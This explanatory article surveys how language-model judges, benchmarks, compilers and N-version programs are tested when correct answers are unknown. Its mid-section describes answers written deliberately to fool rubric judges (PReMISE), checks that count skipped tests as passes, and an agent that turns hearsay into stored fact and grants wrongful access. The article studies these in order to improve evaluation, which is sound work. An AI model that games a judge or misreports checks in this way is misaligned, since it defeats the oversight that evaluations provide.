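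They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including reference solutions that broke the airline's own policy. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. By these figures, agents had solved on average less than 2% of the excluded tasks five times out of five. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the search started from failures, so it was much better suited to finding solutions wrongly failed than solutions wrongly passed.

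*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling from every score category, along with borderline cases and tasks whose scores vary between attempts. For a hallucination judge, that means reading some outputs it flagged and some it did not.

Reading can also show that a judge does not have a suspected fault. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered a fact in a set of source passages, had models answer questions from the altered passages, and used judges to compare the answers with the original passages. Some answers reported that the evidence was inconsistent without accepting the altered fact. The judges flagged about 90% of these answers, which looks like the fault that Rodrigues found.

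However, a person reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, seven of them on answers of this kind, and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the answer contained some other error, such as crediting an accounting rule to the wrong organization. Two more were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. In this study, the automatic labels used to assess the judges were at fault, because they recorded only whether an answer adopted the planted error, while the judges had been asked to find any error.

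### Contrary results and missing human labels

No person has yet completed a similar review for Rodrigues's study. Human labels for 120 outputs are still pending, so "49 of 50" is a count of the judges' majority verdicts. The three judges agreed well (chance-corrected agreement was 0.763), but they could share a tendency to mistake an adopted error for a reported one.

The main result also rests on only ten trials with broadcasting, covering six of the eight travel scenarios. The results with Llama agents are less clear. Exposed Llama teammates asserted the wrong destination in two of 40 outputs, compared with none of 50 for Haiku. The three judges found almost no overall change in the asserted rate, but their interval includes a moderate rise. A later judge, Claude Opus 5.5, split each Llama output into separate claims and found a rise of 0.0437, with an interval from 0.0031 to 0.0844.

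In November 2026, Rodrigues had two other Claude models judge the saved outputs under six versions of the prompt. For Haiku agents planning trips, asserted errors rose by 0.0246 in one of the twelve combinations of judge and prompt, with an interval that excluded zero. In the other eleven, they fell or changed by close to zero. Two of the decreases are weak evidence because one model's replies were often cut off and the analysis counted unreadable labels as "not flagged". Xu's browser-content system had the same flaw, since it recorded skipped checks as passes.

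Rodrigues also ran 40 new trials with broadcasting and 40 without. When a fact counted as asserted only if both judges labelled it so, broadcasting lowered the rate by 0.0505. When one judge's label was enough, broadcasting raised the rate by 0.0161 (interval 0.0024 to 0.0299). Rodrigues had decided in advance to use the less favourable result if the two differed, and so does not claim that these trials show no effect. Even so, the rise is far smaller than the original 0.265.

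The experiment's prompts had invited agents to report conflicts, which might explain why they reported so many. But in other new trials without those invitations, broadcasting still increased the mention-sensitive rate, and by more than before.

The two scores diverged more with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent than with Haiku. In a comparison with 40 trials per condition, 305 of 1,440 replies hit a length limit, 304 of them with broadcasting. An unfinished reply has fewer chances to assert anything wrong. Rodrigues repeated the comparison with 16 trials per condition and a higher limit that no reply reached. When Opus 5.5 was also the judge, broadcasting cut the asserted rate from 0.156 to 0.018, while the mention-sensitive rate rose from 0.345 to 0.573. Both rates moved in the same directions with a second Claude model as judge.

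### Errors that do spread between agents

The withdrawal doesn't show that agents are immune to each other's mistakes. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same evidence with and without a message from another agent. Each agent had to give a single final answer, which a grader compared with the correct one. This design avoids the problem of reported errors because only the final answer counts.

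Of 2,667 questions that agents could answer correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the message. In the worst combination of model and task, the share was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these changed answers, and 77 matched the wrong answer in the message. Relabelling the message as unverified made no detectable difference.

Agents can also turn a reported claim into an asserted one. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores as fact that Alice became an administrator. A later step then gives Alice access she should not have. This memory would pass a check of whether the claim survived the rewriting, because only the "someone said" was lost. Kwon asked two language models to look for such losses in 44 real memory entries. One found only 30% of the 20 faulty entries, and the other found 50%.

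## Language-model judges that miss changes in meaning

Rodrigues's judge flagged wrong values that agents had merely reported. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and give the same verdict after someone edits a text to claim more than its evidence supports. Most studies of judges can't reveal this mistake, because they measure how often a judge agrees with people and with itself.

### Agreement, repetition and position bias

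In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, a judge sees two answers to a question and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The judges made the same choice as human experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

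Norman and colleagues attribute this drop to the correction for chance. But if the three verdicts are about equally common, chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx0.78,$$

well above the 0.48 they report for such a judge. A likely reason for the rest of the drop is that the 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, the judges often picked a winner where people saw none.

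The researchers also ran most of the judges three to five times on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a coefficient of 0.992 on MT-Bench and 0.979 on JudgeBench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It also had the strongest position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.988, and had the second-strongest position bias.

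These two results are compatible, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order. Some stronger models had little position bias. For example, swapping the answers changed Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on only 2% of JudgeBench pairs. The researchers turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

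Judges are also sensitive to how a developer words the request. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that, across 25 judges, verdicts agreed less when the request was reworded than when it was repeated exactly, on all four of its tasks.

The tests of repetition, order and wording all check that the verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, so a judge that gives every text the same score would pass all of them.

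### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also test whether the verdict changes when it should. Let $J(x)$ be a judge's verdict on text $x$, and let $T$ be an edit. They define invariance $S$ and sensitivity $R$ as

$$S=\Pr[J(Tx)=J(x)]\ \text{ for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged,}$$

$$R=\Pr[J(Tx)\ne J(x)]\ \text{ for edits that change the correct verdict.}$$

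Whether the edit $T$ should change the verdict depends on the criterion. Making a sentence more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on whether it overclaims, but it may affect a verdict on tone. The size of the edit isn't a reliable guide, since changing "some" to "all" can make an accurate claim false.

Four imaginary judges show how $S$ and $R$ are related.

| Judge | $S$ | $R$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
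| Always correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives every text the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin between two verdicts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct judge and the constant judge both have $S=1$, but the correct judge has the highest possible $R$ and the constant judge has the lowest. The correct judge and the always-changing judge both have $R=1$ but opposite values of $S$. Therefore, neither $S$ nor $R$ limits the other.

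Chen and colleagues prove that, for any probabilities $s$ and $r$, a judge can keep its verdict with probability $s$ after a harmless edit and change it with probability $r$ after a harmful one. The two probabilities apply to different edits, so each can take any value without affecting the other.

The average gives 0.5 to the constant judge, the always-changing judge and the coin. Any formula that treats $S$ and $R$ symmetrically gives the constant and always-changing judges equal scores. The harmonic mean at least gives both zero, but it also gives the same score to a judge with $S=0.9$ and $R=0.3$ as to one with the figures reversed, even though their faults are quite different.

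### Why judges need the same invariance for a fair comparison

A judge that gives numerical scores also needs a cutoff to turn them into verdicts. Moving the cutoff can raise $R$ at the expense of $S$, so a judge can look more sensitive just because its cutoff lets more small changes through.

Let $R$ be the share of meaning-changing edits after which a judge changes its verdict, and $S$ the share of harmless edits after which it keeps its verdict. Suppose judge A changes its verdict at random, regardless of the kind of edit, so that $S=1-R$ at any cutoff. Judge B is slightly better, with $S=1.05-R$. If a developer runs A at $R=0.9$ and B at $R=0.1$, A seems nine times as sensitive to changes in meaning. But A then keeps its verdict after only 10% of harmless edits, while B at $R=0.9$ would keep its verdict after 15%. B is the better judge at every value of $R$ that both can reach.

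Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a score and applied their own cutoff, chosen to keep $S$ at 0.90 or higher. The judges are only approximately matched on $S$, because some gave so few distinct scores that no cutoff brought them close to 0.90. One judge had only two usable settings and an $S$ of 0.979. Its low $R$ of 0.168 may partly reflect its coarse scoring.

### Seven judges and 342 edited claims

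The experiment tested seven judges in four domains on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. One language model made a small edit to each claim, and a model from a different family checked that the edit kept the facts and style the same and barely changed the length. The judges came from other model families. Three people read the original and edited claims with the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and decided which one, if either, claimed too much.

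The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues kept 246 pairs in which the edit made the claim too strong and 96 in which it made no difference.

People made this decision because models can share a blind spot. In an earlier version, the checking model had to agree that an edit made the claim broader. It rejected all 12 edits that made a claim firmer, each time noting the change but judging it unimportant. That rule would have kept only the edits that a model could already detect, so the measured $R$ would have been too high.

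The researchers also dropped two of their five kinds of harmless edit, padding a sentence and adding an explanatory phrase, because the annotators disagreed too often about them. Some of the padding was not harmless, since a phrase like "as is well known" adds a claim. The reported $S$ therefore covers only changes of format, formality and word order, and including other harmless edits might lower it.

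The judges averaged $S=0.945$ and $R=0.319$. They kept their verdicts after nearly all the harmless edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better.

Haiku's scores were also the least repeatable, with the same sentence getting the same score only 41% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always repeated its score, but its $R$ was only 0.408. Noise alone does not explain Haiku's higher $R$, because harmless edits changed its verdict only 8% of the time.

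### Broader claims and firmer claims

The edits mainly either made a claim cover more cases or stated it more firmly. Suppose a forecasting method was tested in a few trials in one river basin and did better than its rivals in most of them. The sentences below adapt an example from Chen and colleagues.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The method may improve performance in this basin. |
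| Covers more | The method may improve performance in all basins. |
| Stated more firmly | The method improves performance in this basin. |

The evidence supports the original but not "all basins", since nobody tried the method anywhere else. A few mixed trials also don't justify dropping "may". A judge that checks for overclaiming should mark down both edited sentences.

The judges detected 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of those that made a claim firmer, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. Resampling the original sentences gave an interval of 5.2 to 18.9 points. All seven judges detected the broadening edits more often, though one did so by only 0.3 points. The gap was 14.9 points among edits that lengthened the sentence and 7.3 points among those that shortened it, so length doesn't fully explain it.

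| Edit | Kind | Share that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, as from "some" to "all" | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a related field | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Firmer | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general fact | Covers more | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Covers more | 29.9% |
| Add a word like "substantially" | Firmer | 23.5% |
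| Remove a hedge like "may" | Firmer | 21.0% |
| Change the format, formality or word order | Harmless | 2.9% to 8.4% |

The classification is debatable. Chen and colleagues count removing a condition as making a claim firmer, but removing "in dry years" also makes a claim cover more years. Moving those edits to the other group would raise the gap to about 0.16. The researchers found afterwards that a related regrouping explained the differences between edits somewhat better than their own. Judges often miss a deleted "may" or an added "substantially", however the edits are grouped.

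A majority vote may not help with errors this consistent. Chen and colleagues predict that voting will raise $S$ and leave $R$ unchanged, but they haven't yet tested this.

### How validation labels can hide the fault

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a set of labels. This can hide low sensitivity if features unrelated to the criterion predict the labels. In most such sets, the better and worse answers differ in many ways, so a judge that ignores hedges can still pick the right answer for some other reason.

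Chen and colleagues tested five public datasets with simple classifiers that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Four of the datasets consist of pairs of answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Label set | Pairs | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
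| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, and the classifiers did little better than chance on it. Testing answers one at a time on RewardBench and MT-Bench would have understated the problem. If the better answer tends to be shorter, a classifier has to see both answers to use that pattern.

RewardBench was designed to avoid a length bias by keeping preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones. This reversed the bias, so choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench was less affected because it includes each answer in three styles.

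MT-Bench's result is harder to interpret because its labels are real human votes. People may prefer longer answers, or longer answers may tend to have other qualities people value. In either case, a judge can match many of the votes by picking longer answers, without detecting the quality a developer cares about.

The effect can be much stronger when the labels record only how each text was produced. In one set built by some of the same researchers, each text's label depended on which side of a generated pair it came from, and the classifiers predicted 99.6% of the labels. Such labels may be useless for validating a judge even if they are all correct.

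Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a set's *validation power*, which is human agreement with the labels minus the best surface classifier's agreement. If people match 80% of the labels and a surface classifier matches 67%, the validation power is 13 percentage points, which is the room left to show that a judge measures more than surface features. Even a set with high validation power can't show whether a judge detects a particular change if it contains no pairs that differ in that respect. None of the five sets identifies pairs that differ only in how firmly they state a claim.

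### Reliability coefficients that describe the answers

Developers sometimes assess a judge with reliability coefficients from educational testing, which are convenient because they need no correct labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these coefficients can reflect the answers being judged instead of the judge.

One such coefficient, KR-20, applies to a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no items. If a share $p_j$ of answers satisfies item $j$ and the total scores have variance $\sigma^2$, then

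$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

It is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct verdict.

Zhu constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them, and 180 of its responses were usable. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the 0.52 can't be read as this judge's reliability.

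KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers vary in quality. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only this variation, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Errors can also raise KR-20 if they cluster, for example when a judge is lenient on several items in the same answer.

Comparing the real judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of absent items and rejected 0.1% of present ones, so a gate based on its scores would pass too many answers.

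Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used Cronbach's alpha, the general form of KR-20, as part of a test of four older judges in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They also found that scores on supposedly separate criteria, such as correctness and style, mostly had correlations above 0.93. The judges may not have distinguished the criteria, or the better answers may have been better in every respect. Editing an answer's style without changing its correctness would help to separate these explanations.

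A judge's correlation with correct scores can also mislead when its job is to pick the best of several answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

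Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored two thirds of the pairs as ties. In a test with two answers at a time, asking it to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Low sensitivity can therefore come from the form of the verdict as well as from the judge's inability to detect a difference.

### Answers that satisfy the wording of a rubric

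A developer can also search for meaning changes that a judge will miss. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that requires a helpful, factual and clear answer. A customer asks about returning an electronic device, and the shop's policy allows 30 days. A fluent answer that gives the limit as 60 days may still get a high score, because it sounds helpful, factual and clear.

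One language model sees a criterion and writes a response meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. The judge scores the response from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 7, another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response violates the intent. The *verified fool rate* is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 and that this other model decides violate the intent. The researchers made 500 attempts per criterion.

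The rate for the researchers' original rubrics was 46.4%. They then had a model use failed examples to rewrite criteria, for instance by adding a limit on the score or a statement of what not to reward. For the returns question, a rewrite might cap the score of any answer that contradicts the shop's policy. The researchers accepted a change only if, on a development set, it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement among judges.

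The fool rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement among three judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone who looked only at agreement would have missed the improvement. Similarly, two other sets of rubrics had close agreement scores, 0.558 and 0.582, but fool rates of 51.7% and 33.0%.

These rates depend on the model that checks the violations. When three people reviewed its decisions, a majority confirmed 72.7% of the violations it had reported. If that figure applied both before and after the repair, the rates would be about 34% and 26%, not counting violations it missed. A better attacker might also find more violations. The rates describe deliberate attempts to fool the judge, so they don't predict how often ordinary answers will fool it.

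### Criteria other than overclaiming

Judges can also have low sensitivity to changes other than overclaiming, though the degree varies. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with harmless edits and with edits meant to make answers worse. The judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they decided whether an answer and its working were correct. The ranges below reflect edits written by two models.

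| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict changed after harmless edits | Worse answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | MT-Bench | 5.7% to 6.0% | 63% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MT-Bench | 11.7% to 12.2% | 65% to 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GSM8K | 0.7% | 41% to 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GSM8K | 0.3% to 0.6% | 49% to 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged 96% to 97% of the unedited GSM8K answers and almost never changed its verdict on a rerun, but it missed about half of the edits meant to make an answer worse. Some of those misses may not be errors, because models both wrote and checked the edits and may have left some answers correct. Switching the model that wrote the edits changed the detection rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the harmless edits.

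Chen and colleagues' experiment also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which detected only 24.5% of the edits. Its higher detection rate on MT-Bench suggests that sensitivity depends on the criterion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In the MT-Bench test, any drop in score counted as detecting a worse answer, while a harmless edit could move the score by a whole point and still count as no change. A small random drop could therefore raise a judge's detection rate without hurting its result on harmless edits.

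Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested larger changes with medical rubrics. They paired an answer written to satisfy a criterion with one written to violate it, and the judge's verdicts differed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Reversing the criterion instead of the answer changed the verdict in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the paired answers and reversed criteria, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

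A judge may also detect a fault but fail to penalize it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, reports that they often described an error in their written explanation without lowering the score enough. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' checking model detected that a claim had become firmer but described the change as unimportant. In such cases, a clearer rule about what should lower the score might help more than a model that is better at detecting differences.

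Testing a judge's sensitivity to a new criterion requires small edits that people agree should change the verdict. Such edits are easy to make for arithmetic but harder for a quality like helpfulness. Even with overclaiming, Chen and colleagues' annotators couldn't agree on whether describing something more precisely changes a claim. In one batch of 46 such edits, one annotator thought 32 changed the claim, while the other two thought almost none did. $R$ can't be measured without agreement on the correct verdict.

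## Testing compilers without known correct outputs

A randomly generated computer program usually has exactly one correct output, but nobody knows what it is. This differs from a test of a language-model judge, which can lack a correct verdict because people disagree about what a claim means.

This makes it hard to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. A miscompilation, in which a compiler silently translates a program incorrectly, puts a bug into a program whose source code is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. When compiled with the version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, the function returned true.

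Yang and colleagues found the most compiler bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, each of which does a long calculation and prints a number summarizing the result. A person can work out the correct output of a five-line program, but nobody could reliably follow a calculation this long by hand. The obvious alternative is to compile and run the program, but that relies on a compiler, the kind of tool being tested.

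Testers can instead use a pseudo-oracle, a second program that does the same job and supplies an answer for comparison. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reports that in 1981 Davis and Weyuker recommended writing this second program in a high-level language, because it should be quick to write but can run slowly. Testers of C compilers don't have to write one, because several C compilers already exist.

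### Comparing several compilers

Running several programs on the same input and comparing their outputs is known as differential testing. Csmith, a tool by Yang and colleagues, lets testers do this for C compilers:

1. Csmith generates a random program that prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables.
2. Several compilers, or one compiler at several optimization settings, translate the program.
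3. A script runs each translated version and compares the checksums.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one translation is wrong. With three or more results, the testers suspect the minority and then examine the program by hand.

Comparing compilers on the same program works only if the program has a single correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a compiler may do anything with a program that contains one. The standard leaves another 52 kinds unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Two correct compilers can produce different results for programs with either kind of behaviour, which would cause a false alarm.

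Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these behaviours. It analyses each piece of code during generation, discards any that might break a rule, and wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow. Compilers can still legitimately differ, for example in the size of an integer, so testers compare only compilers that make the same choices.

Regehr, who co-wrote Csmith, estimated that it probably has about as many bugs per line as an average compiler. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that Frama-C, a tool that analyses C code, found development versions of Csmith generating programs with undefined behaviour, although the programs had compiled and run without trouble. Csmith also exposed bugs in Frama-C.

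Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. Adding random programs to the compilers' existing test suites barely raised coverage, even though those programs found bugs the suites had missed.

One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Csmith exposed six miscompilations in a part that the proof didn't cover. It also exposed an error in the formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no miscompilations in the 2011 development version.

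### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing needs only one program and a relation that its answers to different inputs should satisfy. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that

$$\sin(x)=\sin(\pi-x),$$

so a sine function should return the same value for 0.7 and about 2.4416, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

The function may still be wrong even if the two answers match. Any function whose graph is symmetric about $x=\pi/2$, such as twice the sine or a function that always returns zero, satisfies the relation for every $x$.

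A second relation narrows the possibilities:

$$\sin^2(x)+\sin^2(\pi/2-x)=1.$$

The zero function and $2\sin(x)$ both fail this test. But the constant function $1/\sqrt2$ and $-\sin(x)$ satisfy both relations. Checking a single known answer, $\sin(\pi/2)=1$, rules them out.

Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, give an example with a more plausible mistake. The discrete Fourier transform turns a sequence $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$ into its frequency components,

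$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

Suppose a programmer types 1 instead of 2 in the exponent. For the sequence [1, 0, 1, 0], the output should be [2, 0, 2, 0], but the faulty function gives [2, 1−i, 0, 1+i]. A metamorphic test adds a constant $c$ to $x_0$ and requires every $X_k$ to rise by $c$. The faulty function passes because the formula multiplies $x_0$ by $e^0=1$ whatever number the programmer typed.

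The researchers' alternative is to apply the inverse transform and compare the result with the original sequence, which exposes this mistake. This test can still miss other mistakes, such as a transform and inverse that both return their input unchanged.

The choice of relation therefore matters a great deal. Patel and Hierons found that metamorphic tests detected anywhere from 5% to 100% of mutants across published experiments.

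### Changing code that never runs

To test a compiler this way, a tester needs two different programs that should produce the same output. In 2014, Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, introduced a simple way to make them. They call programs $P$ and $Q$ equivalent modulo a set of inputs $I$ if

$$P(i)=Q(i)\quad\text{for every } i\in I.$$

The compiler-testing tool Orion runs an existing program on chosen inputs, records which statements execute, and deletes a random selection of those that don't. The altered program should produce the same output as the original on those inputs, though it may behave differently on others. Orion compiles both programs with the same compiler and runs them on the chosen inputs. If the outputs differ, the compiler has miscompiled at least one of the programs, provided the original is deterministic and free of undefined behaviour.

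Deleting code that never runs can expose a compiler bug. A compiler has to produce correct instructions for every possible input, so the unused code affects how it optimizes the rest. In one case, Orion started with a program from GCC's test suite that stops with an error if any of several stored values is wrong. The values were right, so the error calls never ran and Orion could delete some of them. This made the function containing them small enough for Clang, a C compiler built on the LLVM project, to copy it into the code that called it.

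That triggered a conflict between two of Clang's optimizations. One combined the values in a three-byte structure into a single four-byte read. The other treated this read as undefined, because it went past the end of the structure, and left out instructions that should have set the values. Every compiler the researchers tried had translated the original program correctly, so comparing compilers on that program would not have revealed the bug.

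The table compares the two projects' results. The breakdown for Orion comes from slides by the group at UC Davis.

| | Csmith | Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Different compilers or settings | Two programs, one compiler |
| Period | Three years | Eleven months |
| GCC bugs | 79 reported | 79 confirmed |
| LLVM bugs | 202 reported | 68 confirmed |
| Kinds of bug | Mostly crashes | 95 miscompilations, 33 crashes, 19 performance problems |

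These counts don't show which method is better, because the projects tested different versions of the compilers and many of Orion's starting programs came from Csmith. But Orion's high share of miscompilations suggests it is good at finding errors in optimization. The group's later tools also insert code into unused parts of a program or change code that does run. The group's project page at UC Davis lists 1,602 GCC and LLVM bugs, 1,007 of them fixed.

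Each method misses some bugs. A compiler that turned every program into one that prints zero would pass Orion's test, for the same reason that the zero function passes the sine test. Comparing it with another compiler would expose the bug, but comparing compilers can't reveal a mistake they all make.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Two proposals outside compiler testing also assume that separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. Some engineers proposed running several versions of a critical program and using the majority's answer, an approach known as N-version programming. Some also proposed testing two versions by running both on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed.

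Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that examines radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes.

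The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 yes-or-no results per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j).$$

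The two subtracted terms are the chances that no program fails and that exactly one fails. For a million inputs, the formula predicts about 127 shared failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together.

Failures could be strongly correlated even between programs from different universities. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Comparing the two programs' outputs could therefore have missed all of version 8's failures.

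Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared mistakes came from ambiguity in the specification.

Voting still helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a single version failed an average of 702 times in a million, while a majority vote among three would have failed about 37 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

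### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had used a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

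In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiments had not tested whether programs fail independently. One had counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The reply cites a NASA-led experiment with 20 program versions from four universities. The researchers in that experiment, who included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

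The critics could still have been right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but no controlled experiment had tested this. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires, so the assumption may be impossible to confirm for such software.

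In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written from the original specification. They counted 429 shared failures in a million tests, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

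Using different programming languages didn't prevent the shared failures. The Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed together, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so at least 416 of them caused shared failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

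Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

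### What agreement can establish

If two deterministic programs disagree on an input with one correct output, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because its strength depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. If both programs are wrong for unrelated reasons, and each output is equally likely to be any of $n$ wrong answers, they agree with probability $1/n$. Two wrong programs therefore always agree on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, but would almost never agree by chance on a large checksum.

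Programs can agree on a wrong answer when their errors have a common cause, even if many wrong answers are possible. The students' programs reflected shared misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. Yang and colleagues, however, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in optimizations, which work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ greatly between compilers.

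The researchers investigated a program only when compilers disagreed about it, so they would have missed any mistake that every compiler made. If shared mistakes were common, though, some would probably have affected two compilers but not a third, and the manual review would have found them. Compiler writers may also misread the C standard in the same way, but Csmith isn't designed to detect such mistakes.

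### Errors that cancelled in an AI-written operating system

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system written entirely by an AI agent, Claude, which also wrote the tests and the compiler, assembler and linker that build the system. The record of the agent's work contains 113 defects in the system and 12 in the test oracles and their tools. Forty-five of the 113 system defects produced no error message, so finding them required comparing results with the correct ones.

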